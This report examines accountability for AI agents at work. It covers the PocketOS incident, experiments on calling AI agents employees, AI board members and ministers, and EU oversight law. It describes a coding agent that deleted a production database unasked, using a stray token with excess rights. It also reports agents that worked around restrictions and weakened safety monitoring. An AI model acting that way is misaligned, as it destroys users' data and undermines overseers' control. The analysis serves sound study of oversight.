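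Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not talk to the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. But a field study over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found a similar pattern. Describing the study in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić report that workers have to justify AI decisions they did not make. When the workers could not keep learning from the people they explained these decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the system's answer. Requiring workers to explain a decision can therefore weaken their judgement of it.

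A longer chain of AI agents makes it even harder for one person to know what she is answering for. According to SmarterArticles, an article in the journal *Digital Society* calls the loss of moral responsibility from step to step a "responsibility cascade". Suppose five agents handle a company's purchasing: they forecast demand, find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate terms and draft the order. A manager approves the draft. If each step goes right 97% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of orders will contain at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵). The draft may look sensible even if the forecast is wrong. To find every error, the manager would have to check all five steps, which would take up much of the time the company hoped to save.

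Common management advice is to name a human owner for each agent. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. The article recommended naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that uses it. SmarterArticles observes that naming a person is much easier than governing the whole system.

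Naming an owner for an AI agent works well if she can inspect what it does, restrict its access and stop it, and has enough time to do so. Otherwise the company has mainly decided in advance whom to blame. Kiener's idea of taking responsibility helps explain the problem. A director who announces that she will answer for the company's agents has made a choice, and can have an agent switched off if she no longer trusts it. A junior analyst who finds the same duty added to her job description may have had no choice and may have no such power, and her signature would identify her as the owner without making it fair to blame her.

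### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token, a kind of password that lets software give commands to another service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume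 held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds, and the recent backups seemed to have gone too.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Both companies confirmed to 6abc that Railway later recovered the data (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

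Railway gave its own account in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The table draws on both accounts.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the founder's company | Which agent it used, which files the agent could reach, where it kept the token, and whether it had backups elsewhere | It knew that it had stored the token. Crane says it did not know the token could delete volumes. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. |
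| Cursor, the agent's maker | The agent's built-in instructions, and when it had to ask for approval | Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent had ignored instructions to stop. Cursor had no particular reason to know about this token. |
| Anthropic, the model's maker | The model's training, and so its general tendency to guess or to ask | It could test for this tendency, but could not foresee this particular combination of files, token and database. |
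| Railway, the hosting company | What each token allowed, whether a deletion took effect at once, and how backups worked | It knew that users of its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while software sending the same command had none. It did not know that an agent had sent this one. |

Nobody in the table knew that the agent was about to delete the database, and nobody could have stopped it within nine seconds. If responsibility required knowledge and control at that moment, there would be a responsibility gap. But several of them could have prevented the loss earlier. Railway would have rejected the command if the token had worked only for web addresses, and Crane could have cancelled the deletion if it had been delayed for 48 hours. The loss therefore resembles Carol and Dan's crash, because several contributions were harmful only in combination.

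The case against Railway is strong, because it controlled how deletions worked and knew that its software interface lacked a protection that its website offered. Within days it extended the 48-hour delay to cover both. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as admitting some blame. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. On either account, Railway made it easy to create a token with far more access than the task required.

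Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about his own company's choices. He had good reason to be angry, but a rental firm could fairly ask him why PocketOS's only recent backups were with the same host as the database. Anthropic's part is harder to judge without knowing how often the model behaves like this. In his post, Crane put off the question of the model's maker.

Cursor and PocketOS had both relied on written rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands" (commands for managing versions of code) unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent may not have broken the letter of the rule, though any competent engineer would have understood its purpose. Crane concludes that written instructions only advise an agent and something outside the model has to enforce the limits.

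When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and it does look like answering for the deletion, since it gives an explanation and admits fault. But the model produced it afterwards in reply to his question, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. The agent also could not restore the data or make amends in any other way.

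Otherwise, people and companies answered for what happened. Someone left without a car on Saturday could complain to the rental firm, which could complain to PocketOS, which could complain to Railway and Cursor. At each step, a supplier owed its customer something. If PocketOS had been a large company with an employee named as the owner of its coding agent, that employee might have taken much of the blame, although she could not have changed how Railway handled deletions or how Cursor's agent asked for approval.

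### Authors, directors and ministers

Some positions make sense only if the holder can answer for her actions, but organisations have begun to give several such positions to AI systems, at least in name.

Scientific authorship raises the question of who answers for work done partly by AI. American Scientist (2024) gives the example of a researcher who carries out the experiments but has a chatbot write the report. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires every author to have contributed to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A chatbot might well meet the requirements for contributing and writing, so the case for excluding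 it rests on approval and accountability.

Some researchers have tried to credit an AI system while keeping a human as the named author. In *What does generative AI mean for science?*, Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe a physics preprint from February 2026 by four physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI. Weil was listed as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. Readers who find an error can contact Weil, although he may be less able to explain the physics than the four physicists.

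Mathematicians now face the same question far more often. In November 2026, *Quanta Magazine* reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. It is a professional standard, not a law, so it does not stop either company from publishing as it likes.

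Under OpenAI's practice, readers know who is responsible for a paper, since a company can correct it, withdraw it and pay for any damage, but they don't know which person understands the argument. Anthropic's practice is arguably more candid about where the ideas came from, but Anthropic will have to deal with the complaint if a paper by Claude turns out to copy someone's earlier result. A paper could credit the system for the work and separately name a person or company that will answer for it. Who answers for a paper matters least for accuracy in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof whoever wrote it. Drug trials have no such check, so readers depend on someone's word that the patients were real.

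In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with voting rights. Company law in some places would rule this out. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

A director normally has duties to the company, which can sue a director who neglects them. Suing an AI system would be pointless, and this can matter even when human directors outnumber it. Suppose eight human directors split evenly over an investment and the system's deciding vote approves it. Four directors opposed the investment, and the other four can say that they lacked a majority without the system. The board could avoid this by letting the system present its analysis but not vote.

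Public office comes with a further duty to answer to citizens. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, arguing that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. The opposition called the move unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and an AI system cannot stand for parliament. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

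If Diella recommends the wrong company for a contract, Rama may know as little about why as a loan officer does when a system refuses a loan. But he chose to give the system this task and can take it away, which the loan officer cannot do. So members of parliament can fairly demand an explanation from him.

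## How people behave when an AI system is presented as a colleague

Few organisations have appointed an AI system as a minister or a director, but many now present AI agents as ordinary employees. An agent may get a name, a job title and a place on the organisational chart, even if the software has not changed. One logistics company's agent has a job description and performance targets, and a senior executive there called it "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

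Calling an AI agent a colleague may affect how carefully people check its work and whom they blame for its mistakes. An agent that joins a team's discussions may also change how the team works, whether or not it has that title.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the executive and reports a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as employees or teammates, and 23% said their organisation includes AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

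Wiles and her co-authors describe an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger to show what an "AI employee" might do. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends whether to approve, reject or hold each one. It can schedule routine invoices for payment, but no money leaves the firm until a human manager signs off. The firm therefore depends on how well that manager checks the agent's work.

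The researchers tested this with an experiment, which Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, its entry in a public registry of trials, dates to 9–16 January 2026. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field received identical documents, with one of three introductions:

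- The manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

The analysis covers the 813 managers who passed an attention check. Across all of them, presenting the drafts as the work of an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes.

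The researchers then looked separately at managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents, and these managers did respond to the label. The table shows how the results changed when the drafts came from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool".

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | AI agents on the chart: AI tool | AI agents on the chart: change with AI employee |
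|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review when this could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

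The F1 score combines two measures. Recall (R) is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught, and precision (P) is the share of her corrections that concerned real errors:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, her recall is 0.4, her precision is 0.67 and her F1 score is 0.5. In organisations with AI agents on their charts, presenting the AI system as a colleague reduced the average F1 score by 16%. The share of managers who requested further review rose by 44%, from half to almost three-quarters.

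People often quote these results without saying that they apply to a minority of the managers. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by members of the research team, says managers identified 18% fewer errors but does not mention the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, does the same. The exact percentage varies between accounts. The 16% in the March 2026 version of the paper is the fall in the F1 score, while the share of errors caught fell by about a fifth, from 37% to 30%. Heil (2026), in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives 17% fewer errors caught, from a later version of the paper.

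The subgroup result is much less certain than these headlines suggest. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such organisations, only about 60 of them saw each introduction. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the label reduced accuracy by 0.084 more in these organisations than in others, but the range of uncertainty is about 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence is stronger for requests for further review and weaker for responsibility, where the difference between the two kinds of organisation falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Heil adds that this split was not the main one the researchers had registered in advance.

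The researchers also did not decide which managers worked in which organisations. They argue that a label has more effect where the organisation has made it official, and that managers elsewhere may dismiss it as talk. They found that heavy use of AI, being in the technology industry and firm size did not explain the pattern. But managers in organisations with AI agents on their organisation chart were also more junior, with 43% below director level in the survey, compared with 30% elsewhere. Junior managers may be more used to passing work on.

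### Why the label might matter

In an interview with Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made it. A manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that when something goes wrong in that manager's workplace, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

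Wiles also suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad employee. This is often reasonable with people, because a firm has usually interviewed a new accountant and checked her references, and she has her own reasons to avoid errors. Putting an AI agent on the organisation chart provides no such evidence about the agent.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the label from the effect of the story that came with it. Finance managers introduced to the AI tool were told that they had recently started using it themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an assistant she has known for six months, whatever its title. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in organisations with AI agents on the chart did not review his drafts less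 accurately. Familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

It is also unclear whether the extra requests for review were a bad thing. Almost every manager wanted a second reviewer when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers added a reward and a penalty. A manager who asked for one gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more. Since the average manager caught well under half, asking was often the right choice. In organisations with AI agents on their organisation charts, the AI employee label made managers' choices match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

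A second reviewer can catch errors that a careless first reviewer missed, but only if she checks properly. If a manager passes a doubtful invoice to a colleague, the colleague may assume that the manager has already examined it. The researchers did not observe the later review, so they cannot say whether the final documents would have been better or worse.

The "AI employee" label also did not make managers more willing to give the system formal authority. In the AI tool group, about 43% recommended letting the assistant make at least some decisions without human intervention. Presenting it as an AI employee did not significantly change this figure, whereas presenting it as a human employee raised it by 23 percentage points. However, where managers checked the documents less, an AI employee could still gain real authority over them.

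The only clear effect of the AI employee label across the whole sample was to make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. The share who said they would be comfortable rose by 11 points, from 58%. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm's research institute, report that the label did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI. That intention could not have risen much in this sample, because about nine in ten managers in the AI tool group already wanted to adopt AI.

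These results complicate DeChurch's argument that people must see an AI system as a full member of the team to get its full benefit. People may listen more to a teammate, but they may also check its work less. Still, Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that they were not advising companies against putting AI on their charts, and that agents' roles need clear definitions.

### Who gets the blame after a mistake

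The managers in this experiment assigned responsibility for documents that had not yet caused any harm. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied what people think after a mistake is discovered. They ran four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online.

Participants read about two partners at a bank who process loan applications together. One partner is human, and the other is either an AI system or a second human. An investigation later finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants do not learn which partner caused it. In some versions, participants imagined being the human partner, and in others they judged an employee.

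They then rated responsibility on scales from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more of it fell on the participant or the employee they were judging.

| Study and number of people | Mistake | Whose responsibility | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302) | Discrimination | The participant's | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Study 2 (602) | Falsified financial information | An employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 |
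| Study 2 (602) | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Study 3 (296) | Loans too large to repay | The participant's | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Study 4 (601) | Discrimination | The participant's | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Study 4 (601) | Discrimination | An employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the human when the partner was an AI system. The difference ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two values for one of the averages). Each participant in Study 2 read about only one of the two mistakes, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

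Participants who imagined themselves in the team took more of the blame when their partner was an AI system than when it was a human. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI system seems easy to blame because it cannot defend itself. In Study 3, participants assigned about 59 points of blame to themselves and about 41 to their AI partner. Their answers also varied more than those of participants with a human partner, so the average hides considerable disagreement.

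Nyilasy and his co-authors think the main reason is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each partner seems to act on its own judgement. They compare the AI system to the mechanics in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, whom people blamed less than the executives who had pressured them. Participants likewise saw the AI system as working within limits that others had set, so they placed more of the responsibility on the human, who seemed freer to question the result.

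In Study 2, participants assigned the human employee about 12 more points of responsibility when she had an AI partner. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of these points, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have described the employee as more autonomous to justify having blamed her.

The researchers tested two other explanations, and neither accounted for the effect. One was that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they take responsibility to show that they matter. The other was that people blame an AI system less because they see less of a mind in it. The second result is a further reason to doubt that an AI system's place in a team depends mainly on whether people see a mind in it, at least when it comes to blame.

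The effect appeared in all four studies, but Nyilasy and colleagues preregistered none of them. Researchers who preregister a study commit to a plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to choose the most favourable analysis afterwards. All four studies were also set in a bank's loan team, and no participant stood to lose anything by accepting blame. A real loan officer who might lose her job could be quicker to blame the software.

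### Why the two results need not conflict

Wiles and colleagues mainly compared working with an AI employee to working with an AI tool, and found that some managers took less responsibility with the AI employee. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and found that people took more responsibility with the AI partner. Because the studies made different comparisons, their findings don't necessarily conflict.

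Suppose a manager would accept 60 points of responsibility for a report she had drafted with an AI tool, 50 if an AI employee had drafted it and 40 if a human employee had. Her answers would fit both results, because calling the tool an employee would reduce her share by 10 points and replacing the human employee with an AI employee would increase it by 10.

Wiles and colleagues also had a group with a human employee, which allows a partial check of this explanation. In organisations without AI agents on the chart, managers took about four points more responsibility with an AI employee than with a human one. This difference is in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues' result, but it is small enough to be due to chance. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, managers took less responsibility with an AI employee than with a human one. The effect Nyilasy and colleagues found may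 therefore be weaker, or even reversed, where an organisation has made an AI system's position official.

The two groups of participants also had different tasks. The managers reviewed documents and said who was accountable for them, and they could assign some of the responsibility to their team or to the organisation's leaders. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants judged a mistake that an investigation had already found, and could choose only between the two partners.

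People may well check an AI colleague's work less carefully, and judge the person overseeing it more harshly if it goes wrong. Heath Ledger's manager might check an invoice lightly because she thinks of it as the agent's work. If the firm then pays the wrong supplier, her colleagues might blame her more than if a human clerk had prepared the invoice. Neither experiment followed anyone through both stages, but if both effects occur in the same firm, the manager would more easily become a moral crumple zone.

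### A voice without a vote

An organisation could let an AI system take part in discussions without giving it a job title. It might expect this to be harmless as long as a human makes the final decision, since people can ignore bad suggestions.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested a very similar set-up. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, choose images and generate new ones. The only thing it could not do was submit an ad, so the human always decided which ads were ready.

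The people who worked with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work, though they still had to submit every ad themselves. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the person with formal authority left more choices to a capable subordinate.

Human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker than human pairs, with better text but worse images. Because a human pair has two workers, this implies that a human-AI team made about a quarter fewer ads than a human pair. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

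The ads made by human-AI teams were also more alike, especially where people had delegated more. This could be hard for any one person to notice, because each ad may look good on its own. But a charity that wants to find out which of ten messages attracts donors will learn little if all ten make nearly the same point.

People working with an agent also sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of these concerned the task, such as instructions and plans. In human pairs, the share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026), another field experiment, treats social engagement as one of three pillars of collaboration, alongside better performance and the combining of expertise. People seem to do without some of that social engagement when their partner is an AI.

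People may lose little while working with an agent if they chat with it less. Ju and Aral found that friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower productivity and poorer ads in human-AI teams. But they did not assign people to chat more or less, so those who gave clear instructions may simply have been better at the job. Someone who works mostly with agents might get less practice at the friendly conversation that helps human teams.

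### How an AI system's manner affects a group

Each team in the advertising experiment had only one human, so there was no other person whose behaviour could change. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others included one or two AI agents. The researchers did not tell participants that any of the others might be artificial, and everyone appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

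In a ten-minute text chat, each group ranked items by their usefulness after a crash in the snow, discussed an ethical dilemma about self-driving vehicles, or worked on a piece of creative writing. Agents with a supportive persona encouraged others and looked for agreement, while those with a contrarian persona questioned and challenged what people wrote.

Participants were poor at detecting the agents, but the agents' manner still affected them. Contrarian agents reduced psychological safety, people's sense that they can admit a mistake or suggest an untested idea without suffering for it. They also made the discussion worse, according to outside raters. Supportive agents improved the discussion but did not change psychological safety. These effects remained after adjusting for how well people detected the agents.

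The agents had no vote. People completed the task alone before and after the discussion, so an agent could influence their answers only through the chat. This seriously weakens the idea that an AI system's contributions are harmless if a human makes the final decision. A surgeon can reject a system's poor suggestion, but if its manner has discouraged a nurse from mentioning a doubt, the surgeon cannot take that doubt into account.

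A team may still need to hear an AI system's objection, even if it makes the conversation less comfortable. The experiment had no groups in which a human played the contrarian, so it cannot show that an AI contrarian does more damage than a difficult colleague. However, a contrarian persona that a supplier builds into a product can, unlike a difficult colleague, appear in thousands of teams at once.

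The experiment kept the AI system's identity secret, which limits how far its results apply to ordinary workplaces, where employees usually know which of their colleagues is an AI system. Knowing this may help them take its criticism less personally, but it might also cause other difficulties.

### When people believe their teammate is an AI system

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) examined this possibility with a spacecraft simulation in virtual reality. Three teammates, each with a partial view, controlled different movements of the craft and tried to steer it through a series of rings. Ten teams consisted of three participants. In another twelve, two participants worked with Alice, a human expert at the task whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent.

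The teams with Alice did worse, although one of their members was an expert. Going by the reported test results, the kind of team accounted for just over half of the variation in the number of rings teams passed. There was no clear difference when the rings were large, but the all-human teams did better when the rings were smaller and the task was harder.

Teams with Alice also talked less often and for less time. The kind of team accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they spoke and 26% of the variation in how long. Alice's human teammates moved their controls more than people in the all-human teams did, even though Alice used hers about as often as a human in the same role. Qin and her co-authors suggest that the participants were trying to make up for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings. Alice's teammates also had wider pupils, which the researchers take as a sign of greater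 arousal.

The teams talked less, but this cannot be the whole explanation for their worse performance, because the all-human teams were also ahead in trials where the researchers forbade all communication. The extra control movements are a more plausible explanation, since three people who share a spacecraft can easily overcorrect for each other.

An AI teammate does not affect communication in the same way in every kind of work. Communication fell in the spacecraft study, but in Ju and Aral's study people sent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. Their participants could get an ad made by writing instructions to the agent, whereas the spacecraft's pilots controlled the movements themselves and had to act within seconds.

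The spacecraft study is small, and the researchers tested the all-human teams in a separate phase before the teams with Alice. Alice's teammates may have reacted to how this expert flew or spoke as well as to the belief that she was artificial. A stronger test would present the same expert as a human to some teams and as an AI system to others.

Over the three sessions, participants came to rate Alice more highly for leadership, helpfulness and trust. But the all-human teams, which had no clear lead in the first session, were well ahead in the second and third. A manager who only asked staff whether they were getting used to their AI teammate could hear encouraging answers while the team fell further behind.

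## Why a human should make the final decision

Many people who welcome an AI system's advice still want a human to make the final decision. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) reports this view among surgeons, and *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which patients preferred clinicians to AI for decisions about their care.

There are four main arguments for having a human make the final decision. First, a decision needs someone who can answer for it. Second, the people it affects may have a claim to a human judgement that they can contest. Third, many decisions involve choosing between values. Fourth, AI agents sometimes do things nobody told them to do. Each argument justifies a somewhat different role for the human.

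### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision goes wrong, the people it harms need someone who can answer for it. An AI system can explain the decision but cannot make amends or be penalized, so it seems that a human should make the final decision.

Whoever answers for a decision need not have made it. A hospital answers for its surgeons' decisions, and parents pay for the window their child breaks. In their NASA paper *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) apply this to aircraft that would keep clear of each other automatically. They hold that people can delegate the authority to act to a fully automated system, but that accountability must stay with people or organisations. They expect it to shift from pilots and controllers towards the companies that operate the aircraft.

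It is unfair to make people answer for choices they could not influence, as when a loan officer has to answer for a system's refusal of a customer. A person who makes the final decision has that influence, but so does a manager who decides what the system may do, monitors its performance and can switch it off. Answerability is therefore a reason for human control at some level, but not necessarily for a human decision in every case.

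### A judgement that people can contest

Lucie's mortgage application failed after a system gave her a score of 550. She may have missed some payments because she was ill. If the system can't take her illness into account, she needs a person who can listen to her and decide whether it matters. She may also feel that a bank with so much power over her life owes her a hearing, even if the decision stays the same.

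Preferring a human decision-maker doesn't always entitle someone to one. Patients might prefer the most senior surgeon for every operation, but hospitals don't have to provide that. Lucie has a stronger claim because the bank may have made a mistake that she is well placed to point out. When Ryan and colleagues held online discussions with 159 people in Michigan, participants wanted to know when AI was involved in their care, how it worked and who was responsible for it. Without this information, people can hardly contest a decision.

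However, people usually contest decisions after they are made. A speed camera can issue fines automatically if drivers can appeal to an official who can cancel them. The argument that people should be able to contest decisions therefore often supports a right of appeal to a human, without requiring a human to make the first decision.

A human should consider a case before the decision takes effect if the harm would be hard to undo or the people affected are unlikely to complain. An appeal is much less useful to someone who has already had the wrong operation, and some people with a good case never appeal because they lack the time or don't know they can.

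### Choosing between values

Suppose an AI system estimates the results of two operations for a patient with a brain tumour. If the surgeon removes the whole tumour, the patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years and a 40% chance of losing her speech. If the surgeon removes only part of it, the chances are 60% and 5%. Even if all four figures are right, which operation is better depends on how much the patient values being able to speak.

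Let survival with speech count as 1, death as 0 and survival without speech as v. If the two risks are independent, the full operation is better when

0.7(0.6 + 0.4v) > 0.6(0.95 + 0.05v),

which is true if v is greater than 0.6. The system can calculate this threshold, but only the patient can say how much her speech is worth to her.

A good guess about what a patient would choose does not give anyone the right to choose for her. This is true even though a system might be able to estimate v from what she has said, perhaps better than a hurried surgeon would. Surgeons ask for consent even when they are sure of the answer. Ehsan Jazini, a spinal surgeon whom Congdon interviewed, says of his patients that "ultimately, it's their decision".

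The argument from values also counts against letting the surgeon decide, because her knowledge of tumours gives her no special authority over how much the patient should value speech. It therefore supports a decision by whoever is entitled to settle the question, not by just any human. In surgery this is normally the patient, and in a town that can afford either a new school or a new road, it is the elected council.

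The argument is also weak when everyone wants the same outcome, or when the right people have already chosen between the competing values. Once a council has decided that the poorest families will get school places first, working out which families qualify is mostly a factual question.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Those three arguments would apply even to an AI system that never made a mistake, but the fourth concerns the agents that exist now. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. That month, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Like the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, these agents went beyond what people had asked of them.

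Giving a human the final decision protects against this only if the agent cannot act without that person's approval. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had no chance to refuse the deletion, because the agent never asked him. A bank that releases a payment only with a code from an employee's phone offers better protection than an instruction to the agent to ask first.

An agent may also take thousands of small steps in a day, far more than anyone could approve. The risk that agents will exceed their instructions is therefore a reason to require human approval for steps that could cause serious loss or are hard to undo, but a much weaker reason to require it for the rest.

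This argument may also weaken as agents improve. If they exceeded their instructions less often than employees do, it would no longer be a reason to prefer a human, but the patient would be just as entitled to choose her operation.

### What EU law requires

EU law includes two important provisions on human involvement in automated decisions, but neither gives people a general right to a human decision.

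Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
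- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or *override* it, which means rejecting its recommendation in favour of another choice;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 thus requires that a human be able to step in, but it generally doesn't require a human to make each decision. A bank could accept every score a system produces, even though its staff are able to override them. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police, border control and some other authorities.

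Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show who the overseer is, but not whether she has time to examine a case or what happens to her if she often disagrees with the system. The Act does not mention either point explicitly, though "support" could cover both.

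These duties are not yet in force. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human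 intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Lawyers disagree about what kind of rule this is. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain that it can be read as a prohibition or as a right of the person affected. If it is a prohibition, a bank that makes such decisions outside the exceptions breaks the law even if no customer complains. If it is a right that customers must invoke, the bank may continue until someone objects.

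The word "solely" in Article 22 causes a further problem. If an employee looks at Lucie's score for ten seconds and clicks "reject", the bank can argue that a human was involved and the article does not apply. Lucie would then be worse off than if no human had been involved, because she could lose her right under the article to contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But it remains unclear how much an employee must do before her involvement counts.

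### A signature on someone else's choice

The main objection to having a human make the final decision is that the human may merely sign off on the AI system's choice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the human would then have formal authority while the AI system had real authority. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, and questions the assumption that it preserves accountability.

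In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable by leading people to assume that a human will correct the mistakes. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

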